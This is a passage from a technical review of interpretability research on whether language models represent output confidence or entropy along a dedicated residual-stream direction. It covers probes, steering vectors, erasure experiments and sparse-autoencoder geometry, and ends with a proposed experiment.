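Even when a dense subspace is real, the latents in it may not point along the signals that the model uses. The earlier workshop paper found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points arrive at the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Sun and colleagues explain that this happens because dense signals are active together so often that any set of mixtures reconstructs them about equally well. Latent 14325 could therefore point mostly along entropy, with some of another dense signal mixed in. A small overlap between that latent and another one would not show that confidence itself is nearly orthogonal to anything else.

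Rarely active latents can have this problem too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders across random seeds, models and layers, and found that individually unstable latents tend to lie in reproducible subspaces. Most of the unstable latents were rarely active and contributed little to the reconstruction, so frequent use alone doesn't make a latent's direction unstable.

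Cross-layer transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a model's MLP layers compute instead of the activations themselves, give a different geometry. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ten densest features of a transcoder with 30 million features. The researchers found plausible meanings for six, mostly to do with grammar and punctuation, and none was confidence. They were surprised that such dense features existed, because a transcoder that large could have split them into many rarely active ones.

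The ten features did not form antipodal pairs. Two with nearly complementary meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it may, had a cosine of only −0.14. The features for content words, line breaks and commas had cosines of about 0.5 with each other, so the ten weren't all close to orthogonal either. Anthropic notes that transcoder features describe computations, so their directions need not match those of autoencoder latents. The note is informal and covers only ten features, but it gives reason to check whether antipodal pairs among autoencoder latents depend on the method.

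The dense subspace also changes with depth. Sun and colleagues measured the median angle between the dense subspaces of different layers of Gemma, where 0° means complete overlap and 90° means none. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ strongly from both, and the number of dense latents rises in the final two, as the null-space and letter latents appear. If the entropy pair has its own dimension, this is probably true only near the output. That fits a signal that is useful mainly for the final prediction, but not one dimension being reserved for confidence throughout the model.

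None of these studies measured capacity. Sun and colleagues report each latent's largest overlap with any other latent, but capacity depends on its total overlap with all of them. One could estimate that total from the decoder directions, counting each antipodal pair as one signal, because otherwise the capacity could not rise much above 1/2 even if the pair overlapped with nothing else. Density could explain the entropy pair's capacity only if that capacity were well above the 0.12 of random directions and also higher than that of rare latents in the same dictionary.

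## What probes and steering show about confidence directions

A linear probe predicts a label, such as whether an answer is correct, from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Steering changes the activations to test the effect on the output. With both methods, researchers choose the property first, so they can look for confidence directly instead of recognising it in a dictionary of latents. But most have chosen answer correctness or the model's stated confidence rather than output entropy.

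Researchers find a confidence direction either by training a probe to separate two groups of activations, such as those for correct and incorrect answers, and using its weights, or by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The mean difference includes every feature whose average strength differs between the groups. A probe's weights can also subtract noise from features that overlap with the signal, so the two methods can give different directions even on the same data.

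### One direction or several

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated how many dimensions a model uses to represent whether an answer is correct. They tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They gave each model a question followed by a correct or incorrect answer and recorded the residual stream at the last token. At the best layer, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97.

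They then reduced the stream to a few directions with partial least squares, which picks directions that vary with the label, and trained probes on those alone. Performance peaked at two to eight dimensions in every model and then fell. In GPT-2 Small, the AUC was 0.72 with one dimension, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. The fall suggests that the later directions mostly added noise.

The models may still have only one signal for correctness, not two to eight. A linear probe combines all its dimensions into one weighted sum, which amounts to a single direction in the full stream. If the signal's direction overlaps with that of a common content feature, a reading along the signal's direction also picks up that feature. A second dimension lets the probe measure the content feature and subtract it, so two dimensions predict correctness better than one even though only one carries the signal.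 In all 11 models, a single dimension came within 0.07 of the best AUC.

Cho and colleagues leave open what the individual dimensions encode. They also searched for the smallest subspace that matters causally, in five of the models. For this they learned a set of directions such that exchanging the activations' components along them, between a correct and an incorrect answer, flips the predicted correctness. The best results came from one to five dimensions. The peaks are shallow, however. In GPT-2 Small the AUC was 0.762 with five dimensions and still 0.735 with 32. (They also cite Joshi and colleagues (2025) for a low-dimensional direction in the residual stream that accompanies changes in calibration across layers.)

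If a model represented correctness along one direction in all kinds of text, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on others. In eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. They did worse than chance on a fourth, HaluEval, although probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval had an absolute cosine of 0.08, not much more than random directions would have.

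A shared direction could still exist. A probe trained on one dataset can rely partly on cues that work only in that dataset, and training on several datasets at once reduces that reliance. When Cho and colleagues did this, the average AUC on datasets left out of training rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. The three GPT-2 models hardly improved, but they are both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

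The probes on TruthfulQA mainly detected something other than output entropy. In the four models where Cho and colleagues compared them, token entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only 0.51 or 0.52, while the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. Models often assert misconceptions with low entropy, so a direction that tracked entropy would be nearly useless on these questions. The depth of the best layers is further evidence. In the eight larger models, the probes worked best 46% to 75% of the way through the network, far from the final layer where entropy neurons write.

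Stated confidence and token probabilities also give different directions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Gemma 4 31B answer factual questions with four options. In a separate call, the model rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and it later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The token-based measure was the calibrated probability of the chosen option. For each measure, Kumaran computed the difference in mean activation between the 100 most and the 100 least confident trials, at the token after the answer.

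In layers 31 to 40, where the model's later decision whether to abstain was easiest to predict, the vectors for stated and token-based confidence had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48. Kumaran split each vector into a part shared with the other and a part perpendicular to it. Steering along either perpendicular part changed how often the model abstained, so more than one direction related to confidence affects that decision. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine reached about 0.80, so the vectors were too similar for the split to be informative.

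If these vectors were the directions of two features, the overlap would limit capacity. With both directions at length 1, a cosine of 0.48 allows each feature a capacity of at most 1/(1 + 0.48²), or 0.81, even if no other feature overlaps with it. A cosine of 0.80 allows at most 0.61. But mean differences can overlap when the features don't. Sorting trials by stated confidence also partly sorts them by token probability, because the two measures are correlated. If two orthogonal signals vary equally strongly and have correlation $r$, the cosine between their mean differences is

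$$\frac{2r}{1+r^2}.$$

A correlation of about 0.2 is enough to produce a cosine of 0.4, and a correlation of 0.5 produces a cosine of 0.80. The measured cosines are therefore compatible with orthogonal features.

Trained probes have the opposite weakness, because their weights can be orthogonal even when the features they read overlap. At layer 38 of Gemma 4, the weights of a probe for correctness and of a probe for the later decision had a cosine of −0.01. But probe weights describe how to *read* a signal, which can differ from the feature's own direction. If two features overlap by $\varepsilon$, weights that ignore the overlap have a cosine of $\varepsilon$, and weights that completely cancel the other feature's signal have a cosine of $-\varepsilon$. With partial cancellation, the cosine can be zero.

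### Whether the signal is there on every token

Kumaran also compared two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the question, before the model had seen the options, a probe predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUC of at most 0.53, and predicted the later decision with an AUC of 0.68. At the token after the answer, the AUC was 0.66 for correctness and 0.94 for the decision. Most of the signal therefore appears only once there is an answer to evaluate.

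(The comparison says less about output entropy, which has a value at the end of the question too.)

The decision signal in Gemma 4 looks more binary than graded, even next to the answer. Its values formed two clusters about three standard deviations apart. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

According to Kumaran, earlier work on Gemma 3 27B found that the position just after the answer helps produce stated confidence. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which steering at the last token *before* the answer had no effect on it.

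A signal that exists only around answers is sparse. If a text has one answer every 200 tokens and the signal is active on one token next to each answer, it is active on 0.5% of tokens. The toy models therefore give no reason to expect stated confidence to get its own dimension, and finding that it shares one would not be evidence against them.

The direction in *The Value Axis* is a better candidate for a dense signal, because it can be read throughout a model's answer. The paper investigates whether Qwen3-8B tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed. The researchers wrote 300 conversations in which a model has to rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. To find the direction, they took the first paragraph after the model has discovered the criterion and subtracted the average activation before the point where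 the text meets the criterion from the average after that point.

The resulting direction, called the value axis, also works outside this game. On 455 competition mathematics problems, the stream's position along the axis was higher when the model said its answer was correct, and it dropped when the model began to correct itself. On 225 programming problems, it was higher on average for correct code than for code with errors. These readings cover many successive tokens instead of one token next to an answer.

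But the axis is a dense signal in the toy model's sense only if the quantity the model represents there is defined and varies on every token. Having some component along the axis on every token isn't enough, because that is true of any direction. The likelihood of reaching a goal is defined while the model works on a task, but it is unclear what it would be in the middle of an encyclopedia article. The researchers also found that training the model to prefer certain words raised the value of those words in its own answers but not in the user's messages, so the signal may be specific to text the model itself is writing.

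They built the axis by always subtracting earlier tokens of a paragraph from later ones, so it could also include some of the position signal that autoencoders find in the residual stream. Their test on new criteria doesn't rule this out, because it compares earlier and later tokens in the same way. The results on code are better evidence that the axis carries more than position.

Some uncertainty signals are present before the model starts to answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Mind the Ambiguity*, 2026) used GPT-4o to make medical questions vaguer, then trained probes at the last token of the prompt to tell the vague versions from the originals. Clear and vague questions were linearly separable in several layers of all the models they tested. This uncertainty is about what the user means, and it applies to the question as a whole. The rewriting also removes clinical details, so a probe could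 succeed by detecting their absence.

The prediction is about a direction for output entropy on every token of ordinary text, which none of these studies tested. The closest evidence is still the pair of autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B whose combined activation follows entropy.

### How separate the directions are from content

Liang and colleagues found that directions that the unembedding reads only weakly can predict correctness, but they add almost nothing once the strongly read directions are included. The gains were similarly small when the researchers kept the probe on the strongly read directions fixed and trained a second model only to correct its errors. This seems to count against confidence having its own dimension, since one might expect such a dimension to hold information that the rest of the stream lacks.

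However, redundancy is weaker evidence against a dedicated dimension than it seems. An entropy neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, so anything it writes into the weakly read directions was already present elsewhere in the stream. This copy would be redundant even if no other feature had any component along its direction.

Liang and colleagues report that the full hidden state helped most where the model was confidently wrong. In these cases entropy is least informative about correctness, so the extra information is probably about something other than output confidence.

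Erasing a direction tests more directly whether anything else depends on it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to medical questions it answered correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts. The paper calls these failures overthinking. A probe distinguished them from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

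Liu computed the mean difference between correct and overthinking answers and removed the stream's component along it at layer 16. On 1,273 test questions, this corrected 131 answers and made 177 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Removing each of ten random directions instead raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

Liu gives two interpretations. The direction may be entangled with the computation needed to answer the question, so that erasing the failure signal also removes useful content, or the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. The data fit both equally well, but only the second would allow the direction to be dedicated to a single feature, because entanglement means that several features share it.

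The damage may also be less specific than the comparison suggests. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 1/4,096 of the variance. A mean-difference direction can contain far more, so removing it can change the activations more, whatever it encodes. Random directions with the same variance would be a fairer control. Ten random directions are also too few for a strong rank test. Even if the overthinking direction does more damage than all ten, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Liu's figure of less than 0.02 needs further assumptions about how the random results are distributed. A variant of the erasure that accounted for variation within each group reduced accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not significant.

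The geometry provides better evidence for sharing. By Liu's measure, 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with a general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. This overlap could have resulted from using correct answers in the calculation, so Liu also subtracted the average activation for factual errors from the average for overthinking errors. The result still had a cosine of 0.86 with the general direction. Steering along the general direction reduced accuracy by 12.1 points.

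Liu used a direction for refusing requests as a control. Its cosine with the overthinking direction was −0.008, which is within the range for random directions at this width (typically about 0.016 in magnitude). Refusal is presumably rare in most text, so a signal doesn't have to be dense for its direction to have little overlap with one other direction.

Steering along the value axis also had side effects. In *The Value Axis*, steering Qwen3-8B towards high value made it more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed and less likely to correct itself. It also wrote shorter code with fewer comments and type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds). Steering towards low value produced longer programs with rambling comments.

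These side effects could mean that features for comments or code length overlap with the axis. They could also be normal consequences of confidence, since a model that is sure of its solution may explain it less. One could test this by raising the model's confidence without steering, for example by telling it that its solution passed all tests, and comparing the effect on comments with the effect of steering. If comments decrease by the same amount for the same change in stated confidence, overlap isn't needed to explain the decrease.

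Applying the unembedding to the value axis gives clearer evidence of a link with content. The 30 tokens whose scores rose most included many words of encouragement, such as the Chinese for "go further" and "bonus points". The axis therefore has components that directly promote particular words, unlike the directions that entropy neurons write to. Some of these components may come from the feedback game used to build the axis.

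### Why a good probe is not enough

A probe can find a direction that predicts its label even if the model has no feature for that label. It can, for example, add up the directions of many content features that tend to be active when answers are correct. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has found such a sum or a single confidence signal with its own dimension.

A probe can read confidence accurately even when confidence has little capacity. In the earlier example with 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, confidence had a capacity of 0.12 with random directions but still accounted for about 78% of the variance along its direction. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, reading the stream along that direction distinguishes above-median from below-median confidence with an AUC of about 0.95. That is as good as most of the probes of Cho and colleagues, although confidence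 shares its direction with thousands of other features. A trained probe could do even better by cancelling some of the interference.

Two methods can be equally accurate and still find different directions. Liu used trained probes and mean differences to sort failures into three types. Both methods were right in about 51% of cases, but they relied on different directions.

Erasure has a similar limit if the only test is whether a probe still works afterwards. Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction in five models, and the probe's AUC fell to about 0.5. As they point out, removing one direction is in principle always enough to stop a linear probe from predicting a binary label, so the result doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses. It also doesn't show what else the direction contains.

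Steering shows that a direction can affect the output. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B on 617 held-out questions, steering one way raised the error rate from 0.56 to 0.61, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.52. Random vectors of the same length changed it by less than one percentage point. But if content features share the direction, steering changes them too, and some of the improvement could come from those changes.

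A successful steering vector may also be one of many that work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this with a linear approximation. For a small steering strength $\alpha$ and a steering vector $v$, the logits change from $o_0$ to about

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha Jv,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each logit to each dimension of the stream. If $v_0$ is a vector that $J$ maps to zero, then $J(v+v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. There are infinitely many such vectors if $J$ has any direction that it maps to zero. The output then can't tell us which of them is the direction that the model itself uses. (Since $J$ depends on the prompt, two vectors are equivalent in general only if $J$ maps their difference to zero for every prompt.)

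Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness but not confidence, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting texts with automatic classifiers. The scores changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible.

This test is less convincing than the proof. The random vectors have length 1, while the steering vectors are mean differences and can be much longer. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector of length 5 turns it by only 11°. In another comparison, two methods of finding a positive sentiment vector in Llama gave results with a cosine of −0.54, yet the texts scored about the same. In the linear approximation, vectors that partly oppose each other should have partly opposite effects, unless their other components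 compensate. A simpler possibility is that neither vector changed the scores much.

The linear approximation also fails for some large changes that affect confidence. Suppose a vector lies in the effective null space and is perpendicular to the current stream. The linear approximation predicts that adding it leaves the logits unchanged. That is nearly right for a short vector, but a long one substantially shrinks the logits through normalisation, as entropy neurons do. By the proof's reasoning, adding this vector to any steering vector wouldn't change the steering vector's effect, but at a large enough size it regulates confidence. Researchers who look for a confidence direction therefore need to test large changes as well as small ones.

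### An experiment that would test separation

A proper test would measure output entropy on every token of ordinary text and look for its direction in the model's last layers. It should estimate the direction along which the model *writes* the signal, because a probe's weights can tilt away from that direction to avoid other features that overlap with it. A plain mean difference between high-entropy and low-entropy tokens would mix in content, because names and rare words tend to have different entropies from punctuation. One remedy is to compare tokens where the model's top prediction is the same word but its confidence differs, then average the differences over many words. The test should also estimate the direction separately on news, code and fiction. If those estimates disagree, the model may have no general direction for entropy.

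Next, one would fix the stream's component along this direction at its average and compare the output distributions before and after. These will differ even if the direction affects only confidence, so one would multiply all the new logits by the factor that best restores the original distribution and measure how much of the difference remains. For example, if three logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, doubling them restores the original exactly, so the intervention has changed only confidence. If they become 1, 0 and 0.5, no positive factor can restore them, because the second and third tokens have swapped ranks. Token frequency neurons regulate confidence by shifting logits according to token frequency, so the correction should allow for such shifts too.

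This would show whether the direction matters for content, but rare features could share it and hardly affect the average. To find them, one could compare, for each latent in a large dictionary, tokens where it is active with tokens of the same entropy where it is inactive. If the direction represents only confidence, the stream's average position along it should be the same in both groups. The comparison needs a lot of text, because a latent active on 0.01% of tokens appears only 1,000 times in 10 million.

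Repeating these measurements on other directions would provide controls. Some of these directions should have as much variance as the confidence direction, which random directions usually don't, and others should represent rare features from the same dictionary. The toy models predict that active content features of a given strength shift the reading of confidence less than they shift the readings of equally important rare features. If the shifts are equally large, confidence is no closer to having its own dimension than the rare features are, even if a probe can read it accurately.
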